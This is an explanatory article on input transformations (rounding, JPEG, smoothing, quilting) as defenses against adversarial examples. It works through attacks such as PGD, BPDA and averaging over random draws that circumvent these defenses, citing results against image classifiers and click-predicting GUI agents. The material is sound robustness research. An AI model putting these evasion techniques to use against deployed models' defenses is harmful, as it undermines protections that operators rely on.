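# Input transformations as a defense against adversarial examples

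## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker needs

Input transformations are defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately made small changes to so that a machine-learning classifier gets them wrong. The defender alters the input before passing it to the classifier, for instance by compressing an image, rounding its pixel values, blurring it or rebuilding it with another model. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts defenses into adversarial training, input transformation and detection, and calls adversarial training the most prevalent. Transformations also exist for audio and text, but most of the research concerns images.

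### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. A classifier f turns such a list into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

A 2025 lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, CS231n, gives an example of a classifier that labels a four-pixel image as cat, dog or ship. For each class, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by the class's own weight for that pixel, adds up the results and adds a constant. With the lecture's numbers, the image scores −96.8 for cat and 437.9 for dog, with ship in between, so the classifier outputs "dog". A modern neural network stacks many such layers with non-linear steps between them, but it still takes a list of pixel values and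 produces a list of scores, which a last step usually converts into probabilities.

The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on image x when the true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over the training images is low. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little.

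The same software can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss would change for a small change in each pixel. Most attackers use this gradient.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Lecture notes from MIT show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after someone has added noise too faint for the eye. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. Take a natural image x with true label y. An image x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within a distance ε of x and the classifier gets it wrong:

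‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most work on images measures distance by the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change an 8-bit pixel value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. Some papers also require the classifier to get the original x right.

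The definition assumes that a change this small never alters what the picture shows. It also covers less than what real attackers do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred their images. Carlini and colleagues grant that the budgeted attacker is "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but they defend it because it makes robustness well defined and because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

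### Why attackers look for a direction

A linear classifier shows how changes too small to notice can add up. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the classifier decides between two classes by the sign of a single score,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀,

where every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker may move each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half steps of an 8-bit image. Let the attacker raise every pixel that has a positive weight and lower every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, all in the same direction, and 10,000 of them add 10.

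Now suppose each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random. Each contribution is still 0.001 in size, but they mostly cancel, and the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, reaching 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. The attacker's change is no larger at any pixel, but it has a hundred times the effect. It can lower an image's score from 5 to −5, while random changes will nearly always leave the score between 4.7 and 5.3.

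*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalizes this. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the worst-case shift is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to any one pixel stays at ε. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an exact way to flip the sign of a linear score s, which is to move each pixel by 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, in the direction that works against the score. In the example the absolute weights sum to 1,000, so flipping a score of 5 takes a move of 0.01 per pixel.

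Random noise is a poor substitute in practice too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST handwritten digits with added random noise as large as the attacker's budget. The error rate on adversarial examples was 86.2% with one kind of training noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

In a linear classifier the worst direction is just the list of signs of the weights. A deep network has no single list of this kind, but the gradient with respect to the pixels plays the same part near a given image. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack:

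x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

They took its success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are more non-linear along the line from an image to its adversarial version than in random directions. The linear example still helps explain why direction matters, but it is a doubtful account of what happens inside a deep network. In practice, an attacker can rely on a gradient only close to the point where it was computed.

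### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take small steps and compute the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard attack:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ).

Here xₖ is the attacked image after k steps. The attack starts from the original image x or from a random point within the budget around it. ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image, and taking its sign keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel. The step size α is usually a fraction of ε. The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit, and implementations also keep pixel values between black and white. The attack increases the loss, but it is called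 "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong class, so they replace y with that class and subtract the step instead of adding it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has served well as a test for networks with informative gradients. When it fails to find an adversarial example, there may be few within the budget, or there may be many that the gradient does not point to.

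### Reading the numbers

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Measuring the true figure would require the best possible attack, which researchers usually can't compute, so published robust accuracies are generally upper bounds.

The bound can be loose. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One defense on the leaderboard, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps 18.50% robust accuracy against AutoAttack but 7.40% once further attacks are run with more restarts. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked another model that used this defense. By smoothing out the jumps that the defense puts into the network, their improved attack lowered the same model's measured robust accuracy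 from 50.0% to 0.16%.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, and it need not equal 100% minus robust accuracy. Suppose clean accuracy is 80% and an untargeted attack reduces it to 20%. Of every 100 images, the classifier originally got 80 right and the attack flipped 60 of those, so its success rate is 75%, although the classifier is now wrong on 80% of all images. A targeted attack on the same model would normally have a lower success rate, because it has to produce one particular class. Success with a targeted attack is therefore stronger evidence that an attack works, while a defense is tested more severely by untargeted attacks.

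The standard baseline for any defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images, typically with PGD, and trains the network to label the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as minimizing the worst loss within the perturbation budget instead of the loss on the clean image.

For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, RobustBench gives an ordinary network 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% and 44.04%. The leading entry, whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data, reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.59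 percentage points of clean accuracy on this benchmark. A transformation that needed no retraining and lowered clean accuracy by two or three points would be very attractive if it came anywhere near those robust accuracies under an equally strong attack.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier, including its weights, and the full defense. If the defense uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn at test time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) state this convention in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

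A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, or work with a substitute model. Some query attacks use the model's confidence scores, and others use only its final label. NIST reports that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against the substitute and sends them to the real model. This often works because different models tend to misclassify the same images.

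Gray-box covers everything between white-box and black-box, and papers use the term for quite different settings. For a transformation defense, the attacker's knowledge of the transformation matters most. Some defense papers in 2018 claimed "white-box" security against an attacker who had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the defense. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) rejected both the label and the test, since even a black-box attacker may know that a defense is in place.

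Accuracy under a defense can fall sharply when the attacker knows about the defense. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested transformations that take little compute on AI agents that read web-shop pages, where the attacker supplies content for the page. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against a gray-box attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. Both figures are rough because the test used only 60 pages, but their error ranges do not overlap.

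Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows the defender's method, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle, and allow the defender only a small secret, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues ask that such a secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. New random values that the defense draws for every input meet these requirements, but a single random vector that it always adds to the network's output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

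An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defense is final, using everything the threat model allows them to know about it. Evaluating a defense requires trying such attacks, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the defense is robust. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation.

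### The defended classifier

A transformation defense puts a function t in front of the classifier, so the system computes f(t(x)) instead of f(x). The output of t has to stay close enough to the original for f to recognize the content. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) uses the notation f(t(x; θ)) when t is random, where θ represents the random choices, such as the angle of a rotation or the quality setting of a JPEG file.

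The attacker now needs an x′ within ε of x for which f(t(x′)) is wrong. The budget applies to x′ before the transformation, regardless of how far t then moves the image. The defender cannot tell which images are adversarial, so t has to process all of them, and any damage it does to ordinary images lowers clean accuracy.

Designers have hoped that t would help in three ways. The most direct is by removing the perturbation. In the linear example, a transformation that evened out changes of 0.01 before the classifier added them up would remove the shift of 10. If it did this for every change within the budget, the system would actually have fewer adversarial examples.

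A different hope is that t hides the gradient. The output of a rounding step stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. There may be as many adversarial examples as before, but the attacker can no longer find them in the usual way. To get around this, the attacker can try backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real transformation forward but uses a differentiable stand-in when computing gradients.

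Finally, t may vary unpredictably, so that a perturbation that works for one random draw fails on the next. To counter this, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws to look for a perturbation that works for most of them.

More than one of these hopes can apply to the same transformation. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and its rounding step also blocks the gradient, so either effect alone could explain high robust accuracy against ordinary PGD.

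## Removing the perturbation: what rounding, JPEG, smoothing and quilting do

A transformation t removes a perturbation if the transformed attacked image, t(x′), is close to the transformed original, t(x). The classifier then receives nearly the same input in both cases and will usually give the same answer. If t did this for every x′ within the budget, the attacker's knowledge would hardly matter. But an experiment can only show that t removed the perturbations tested.

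### Rounding a single pixel

The simplest transformation is rounding pixel values to fewer levels, also known as bit-depth reduction. To keep i bits, the defender multiplies each value (between 0 and 1) by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. Three bits give eight levels, spaced 1/7 (about 0.143) apart.

Suppose the attacker adds 0.03 to a pixel whose value is 0.44. The original value gives 0.44 × 7 = 3.08, which rounds to 3 and becomes 3/7, or 0.429. The attacked value gives 0.47 × 7 = 3.29, which also rounds to 3, so rounding removes the change. If the pixel starts at 0.49 instead, the original value still becomes 0.429. But the attacked value gives 0.52 × 7 = 3.64, which rounds to 4 and becomes 0.571, so rounding increases the change from 0.03 to 0.143.

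If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 0.03 crosses a rounding boundary in 0.03/0.143, or 21%, of cases. Those pixels move by 0.143 and the others don't move, so the average change is still 0.03. In the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels described earlier, the attacker moves each pixel by 0.01 to shift the score by 10. After rounding to 3 bits, about 700 pixels change by 0.143 each. Each of these changes shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.143, for a total of about 10. Rounding therefore removes the perturbation at 93% of the pixels but, on average, doesn't reduce its effect on the score. A deep network may react differently to a few large changes than to many small ones, but not necessarily less strongly.

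Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, rounded the outputs of a network's first layer to 3 bits and compared the outputs for clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Rounding brought the two closer together when the attacker's perturbation budget was small, but pushed them further apart once the budget exceeded about 3/255.

Rounding removes more of the perturbation when pixel values cluster far from the rounding boundaries. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so rounding to two levels loses little information, and a pixel at 0.1 stays black even if the attacker raises it by 0.3. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an attack that took the rounding into account. Against perturbations of up to 0.3, two-level rounding raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network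 from 0% to 75.39% and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, against perturbations of only up to 2/255, eight-level rounding raised robust accuracy from 4.20% to 9.12% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.01% to 83.66%.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off. Using a few widely spaced levels makes it hard for an attacker to push a pixel from one level to another, but it discards much of the picture. Adding more levels preserves the picture but leaves a large share of pixels near a boundary between levels. Rounding avoids this trade-off only when an image's pixels form well-separated clusters, which those in photographs generally don't. Rounding can therefore remove the perturbation, but mainly from very simple images.

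### JPEG and the space of ordinary photographs

JPEG compression also rounds, but first it divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and expresses each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the amount of each pattern. It generally uses the largest rounding steps for the fine patterns, so many of them disappear. A quality setting from 1 to 100 controls how much detail remains.

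*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) gives a geometric reason for trying JPEG compression. Image classifiers mostly learn from JPEG files, so their training images lie in a small part of the space of all possible images. An attacker's perturbation will probably push an image out of that part, into a region where training has not constrained the classifier's behavior. Compressing the image again might move it back.

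One study tested JPEG compression at quality 75 against the one-step fast gradient sign method, using the OverFeat network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 58%. The attack reduced it to 23% with a perturbation size of 1/255, and compression raised it to 48%. At 5/255 compression raised accuracy from 11% to 26%, and at 10/255 only from 9% to 17%. The study described JPEG as "far from a solution", since even the largest of these perturbations was barely visible.

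They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. For each attacked image, they took the change that compression had made, shuffled it randomly among the pixels and added the result to the attacked image. Accuracy fell from 23% on the untreated attacked images to 7%. The benefit of JPEG therefore depends on the specific changes it makes to the image. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the benefit to suppressing fine detail.

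Compression can remove the perturbation, but it also removes fine detail that classifiers use. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often leaves too much of the perturbation in place.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tried rounding and two kinds of smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated extreme values. Non-local smoothing searches a larger area for patches similar to the one around the pixel and averages them to try to cancel the noise while keeping edges sharp.

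"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" tested eleven attacks on 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. None of the attacks took the defenses into account. The undefended network classified an average of 2.27% of the attacked images correctly, and its accuracy on clean images was 94.84%. Rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy on attacked images to 44.82% and lowered clean accuracy to 93.11%. Non-local smoothing gave 53.00% on attacked images and 91.18% on clean ones, and a 2 × 2 median filter gave 77.27% and 89.29%.

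The averages combine attacks with very different results. Some attacks change a few pixels by a large amount, which rounding can't undo. Against one such attack, accuracy was at most 10% with 4-bit rounding but at least 85% with the median filter, which is good at discarding isolated outliers.

Among the attacks that change nearly all pixels slightly, the perturbations from the fast gradient sign method survived best, even though it was one of the weaker attacks on the undefended network. With the median filter, accuracy against it was 38%. The filter restored accuracy to between 83% and 88% against the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that works and which fooled the undefended network every time. Xu and colleagues' measurements only partly support their suspicion that the simple attacks survive because they make larger changes. The basic iterative method,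 which repeats the fast gradient sign step, also survived well (56% accuracy with the filter), although its perturbations on CIFAR-10 were smaller than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack that limits the largest change to any pixel.

An attack that is very strong against an undefended classifier can easily fail once the defender alters the image. Testing a transformation with the strongest attacks on the undefended network is therefore a weaker test than it seems.

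Xu and colleagues did not recommend squeezing as a defense on its own, because an attacker who knows that the defender rounds to black and white can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain gray to people, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wanted. They proposed running the classifier on both the original and the squeezed image and raising an alarm if the outputs differ too much. Against attackers unaware of the defense, this method detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on 4% to 8% of clean images. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) soon showed that an adaptive attacker could find images that stay adversarial after squeezing and also pass an early version of the detector.

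### Guo and colleagues' five transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) wanted transformations that would work without a detector. They compared five on ImageNet, including two familiar ones, rounding to 3 bits and JPEG compression at quality 75.

The cropping and rescaling defense takes 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from the 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the classifier's predictions on them. This changes the perturbation's position and scale but does not erase it. The change matters if the attack depends on exact alignment with the network's input.

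Total variation minimization discards part of the image and fills in the gaps as smoothly as possible. The defender keeps each color value with probability one half, chosen at random, and then looks for the image z that minimizes

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

Here x is the incoming image, which may be an attacked one. The mask M is 1 for values the defender kept and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so the first term measures how far z departs from x at the kept values only. The second term is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring rows and neighboring columns in each color channel k:

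TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ].

Total variation is zero in a flat area and high in a speckled one. The weight λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, determines how much fidelity the defender gives up for smoothness. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Guo and colleagues expected dropping pixel values and smoothing the image to remove adversarial perturbations because these "tend to be small and localized". The perturbations are small, but it is doubtful that several standard attacks produce localized ones. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, the fast gradient sign method changed more than 99% of the pixels in color images. When the defender drops half of the values, the other half still carry the perturbation, and only the smoothing can reduce it. In Guo and colleagues' example images, the perturbation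 nearly disappears from the plain background, but the method also alters the more detailed parts of the picture.

Image quilting replaces the whole picture with small patches from clean training images. The defender first collects a million of these patches, each 5 × 5 pixels. For each position on a grid over the incoming image, the defender finds the K stored patches closest in pixel values to the patch there and picks one of them at random. Neighboring patches overlap, and an algorithm joins them along the seam that makes the edges least visible.

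Every pixel of the quilted image comes from a photograph that no attacker has altered. The perturbation can still affect the result, because the attacker's pixels determine which stored patches count as closest. When a patch is almost equally close to two stored patches, a tiny change can switch which one replaces it, just as adding 0.03 to 0.49 changes the number it rounds to. Chen and colleagues note that their argument about rounding extends to defenses that work on patches.

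### What the attackers knew

Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 76% accuracy on clean images. They tested four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, a Carlini–Wagner attack, and DeepFool, which moves the image step by step toward the nearest class boundary. They measured a perturbation's size as its Euclidean length divided by that of the image. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a size of 0.06 means a typical change of 0.03 per pixel, or about 8/255.

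In the first experiment, the attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the transformation, which the defender added only at test time. Averaging over crops gave the right answer for 40–60% of the attacked images, and total variation minimization and quilting for 30–40%. Cropping had an advantage because the network had already been trained with random crops. With quilting, accuracy hardly fell as the attacks got stronger, but it was already low on clean images.

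Guo and colleagues then trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same adversarial images, which they had made by attacking the original network. This is a transfer attack, because the attacker has neither the new weights nor the transformation. All the defenses did much better. With quilting, 80–90% of the attacks failed, even at perturbation sizes near 0.08. Accuracy was lower. At a size of 0.06, the quilting network classified 64–66% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 70% of clean ones.

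Combining defenses helped a little. Averaging the predictions from quilting with those from ten total-variation reconstructions, and adding random crops, raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Switching to a different network architecture from the attacker's added another 2 to 3. The best combination reached about 71% against all four attacks.

In another experiment, the attacker had the weights of the retrained networks but still did not use the transformation. Rounding and JPEG were weak defenses. With the other three, the networks classified up to about half of the attacked images correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent at a perturbation size of 0.06. Its last row shows a network trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made by attacking several other networks.

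| Defense and attacked network | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Iterative version | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting, attack on the original network | 70.07 | 65.45 | 65.59 | 65.20 | 64.11 |
| Quilting, attack on the retrained network | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Total variation, attack on the retrained network | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
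| Cropping, attack on the retrained network | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

A good part of the 80–90% for quilting must have come from the attacks transferring badly to the new network. In the two quilting rows, the transformation and the perturbation size are the same, yet accuracy drops by 26 to 34 points when the attacker works on the right network. If quilting simply erased perturbations of this size, it should not matter much which network the attacker had used to make them.

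The transformations score much higher than ensemble adversarial training on three of the four attacks, but the attacker had access to the complete ensemble-trained defense and lacked access to the transformations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this difference favors their method, but point out that ensemble adversarial training has its own advantage because it uses prior knowledge of the attacks.

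"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" only partly attributes the success of the best transformations to removing the perturbation. It argues that a strong transformation should also be non-differentiable and random. The paper predicts that a median filter would be a weak defense because an attacker can compute gradients through it, whereas choosing a patch from a database provides no gradient to follow. Randomness forces the attacker to find one perturbation that works across a distribution of transformed images, which is harder than fooling the classifier on a single image.

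Both arguments are plausible, but these experiments could not test the one about gradients, because no attack included the transformation and so none needed a gradient through it. Randomness also cannot explain quilting's best result, because Guo and colleagues set K to 1 in the first two experiments and always took the closest patch. When Athalye and colleagues included the transformations in the attack, accuracy under the strongest of these defenses fell to 0%.

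### The same test in 2026

Experiments of this kind still produce impressive results. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacks two models that take a screenshot and an instruction and output the coordinates of the point to click. The attacker changes each pixel by up to 16/255 so that the click misses the intended button or, in a targeted attack, lands on an element the attacker chose.

Ran and Zhao then applied JPEG at quality 75 or a slight Gaussian blur to the finished adversarial screenshots. On the OS-Atlas model, the success rate of untargeted attacks fell from 75.07% to 19.61% with JPEG and 20.92% with blur. On UGround, it fell from 72.93% to 16.83% with JPEG and 13.09% with blur. The success rate of targeted attacks, originally 44.86% on OS-Atlas and 62.67% on UGround, dropped below 5% in every case.

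The number of remaining untargeted successes overestimates how much of the attack survived, because compression causes some failures by itself. Compression alone lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%, so at least 63 of the 1,071 attacked tasks would have failed after compression even without the attack. UGround's accuracy on clean screenshots fell by less than one percentage point.

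By contrast, Dziugaite and colleagues found in 2016 that JPEG at the same quality barely helped against a smaller perturbation of 10/255. The models and tasks are very different, but the pattern resembles the one in Xu and colleagues' results, where crude one-step perturbations survived squeezing better than carefully optimized ones. MissClick optimizes its perturbation for 100 steps against the model's exact response to the unprocessed screenshot, and none of those steps optimizes it to survive compression.

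Ran and Zhao warn that their results do not establish robustness against an attacker who optimizes through the preprocessing. In the test of web-shopping agents mentioned earlier, accuracy with JPEG compression fell sharply once the attacker knew about it.

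## Non-differentiable transformations and how attackers replace the missing gradient

An attacker who knows that the defender rounds or compresses the image still has to work out which way to push each pixel. PGD gets this from the gradient of the loss. With a transformation in front of the classifier, the loss on an input x becomes L(t(x), y), and the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

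∇ₓL(t(x), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(u, y), where u = t(x).

The right-hand factor is the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, which the attacker can compute as before. J is the Jacobian of t, a table of how fast each output value changes with each input value. If J is useless, the product is useless too, no matter how vulnerable the classifier is.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

A function t is differentiable at x if there is a table J such that, for small changes δ,

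t(x + δ) = t(x) + Jδ + an error that shrinks faster than δ.

Rounding to 3 bits fails this test at a pixel value of exactly 0.5, where the output jumps by 0.143 however small δ is. An attack will rarely land on such a point. More often, the derivative is missing because the attacker's software cannot compute it, for instance when t calls an external JPEG program or searches a database of patches.

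Rounding has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values. The chain rule multiplies by this derivative, so the gradient with respect to the input is also zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. Quilting behaves similarly because a very small change to the image usually doesn't change which stored patches are chosen.

A derivative can also exist, be non-zero and still mislead an attacker. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds images and whose gradient standard software can compute. Accuracy was 79.20% without an attack and 78.92% after 400 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. It was 79.22% when a random vector replaced Hyperprior's gradient, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attacker than noise.

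Athalye and colleagues call all of these shattered gradients, one of three types of obfuscated gradients. Stochastic gradients come from random transformations, where the gradient for one draw is of little use for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defense that runs a network many times in a row, because multiplying many factors gives a tiny or enormous product. They attack this last type by rewriting the input as x = h(v), with h chosen so that t leaves every h(v) unchanged. The attacker can then search over v and skip t.

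Gradients can disappear even without a defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on images from voting ballots. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. When a network is so confident in the right answer that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, that difference is zero. A modified loss function solved the problem.

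### Hiding a gradient and removing an adversarial example

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/255. An ordinary 8-bit image file contains only such values, so t changes nothing, and the same adversarial files fool the classifier with or without the defense. But J is zero almost everywhere, so PGD through t makes no progress, and a careless evaluator would report robust accuracy close to clean accuracy.

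This attacker only has to leave t out. But when t also alters the image, as 3-bit rounding and JPEG do, the perturbation must still work after the alteration, so the attacker needs to account for what t does without relying on its derivative.

### BPDA with the identity function

Backward pass differentiable approximation, the attack that Athalye and colleagues introduced for this purpose, is simplest when the transformed image resembles the original, t(x) ≈ x. The attacker then treats t as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1, but only when computing the gradient:

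∇ₓL(t(x), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(u, y), evaluated at u = t(x).

One attack step goes as follows:

1. Apply the real transformation to the current image, u = t(xₖ).
2. Run the classifier on u and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of u.
4. Apply that gradient to xₖ as if it belonged there, take a PGD step and project back to within the budget.

In this example, a defender rounds pixels to 3 bits, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.03, in steps of 0.02. A pixel with value 0.49 is rounded to 3/7, or 0.429, where the loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness. The derivative of rounding is 0 here, so the true gradient is 2 × 0 = 0 and ordinary PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. BPDA replaces that derivative with 1, which gives a gradient of 2 × 1 = 2, and raises the pixel to 0.51. The classifier then receives 4/7, or 0.571, because 0.51 × 7 = 3.57 rounds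 to 4. If the loss keeps rising at the same rate over that distance, it increases by about 0.29.

The stand-in predicted a rise of only 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The actual rise was seven times larger, but PGD uses only the direction, which was correct. If a pixel starts at 0.44, the same attack raises it to 0.47, the limit of the budget, and the classifier still receives 0.429. BPDA finds the pixels where the change survives rounding, but it cannot undo the protection at the others.

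Attackers can replace rounding's slope of 0 with a slope of 1 because rounding works like a staircase, which is flat on each step but climbs as fast as a ramp over several steps. The identity function is that ramp, and it roughly matches how rounding responds to changes large enough to matter, though not to infinitesimal ones.

Before the attack was introduced, researchers were already using the same trick, called the "straight-through estimator", to train networks with rounded values. It is now routine in attacks. For example, *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) differentiates directly through a blur and uses the straight-through estimator for bit-depth reduction.

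### A general stand-in, and why it belongs on the backward pass

Some transformations don't return an image. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones, in which entry k of l is 1 if the value exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was designed to break the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Because it turns one number into several, an attacker can't replace it with the identity function when computing the gradient.

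In the general version of BPDA, the attacker chooses any differentiable function g that approximates t, and uses the Jacobian of g in place of J. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues let entry k of g be

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which is zero up to k/l and then rises with a slope of 1. Rounding it up to a whole number gives the real code. As an approximation it is crude. For a pixel of 0.66, the first entry is 0.56 instead of 1, and the seventh, the next one to switch on as the pixel brightens, has a slope of zero.

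The attacker still uses the real t on the forward pass. If g replaced t there, PGD would attack a different classifier, f(g(x)), and could find images that fool it only because g and t disagree. Those images would fail on the real system. The classifier's gradient would also be computed at g(x) instead of t(x). When g is used only on the backward pass, its errors affect the direction of a step, but the loss is still computed with t. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both passes made the attack on thermometer encoding many times less effective. An attack with an approximate gradient usually needs more steps.

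Thermometer encoding appeared to give 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) when tested with an attack that the defense's designers had built for its discrete codes. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at the full budget. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, BPDA reduced the claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training alone. They attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

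### The defeat of the 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the other two were forms of adversarial training. The team's attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits set in each defense's paper.

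One of the seven defenses was Guo and colleagues' set of five transformations. For 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression, BPDA with the identity function was enough. Random cropping is differentiable, so the attack only needed to average gradients over random crops. Total variation minimization and quilting are random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined averaging with BPDA.

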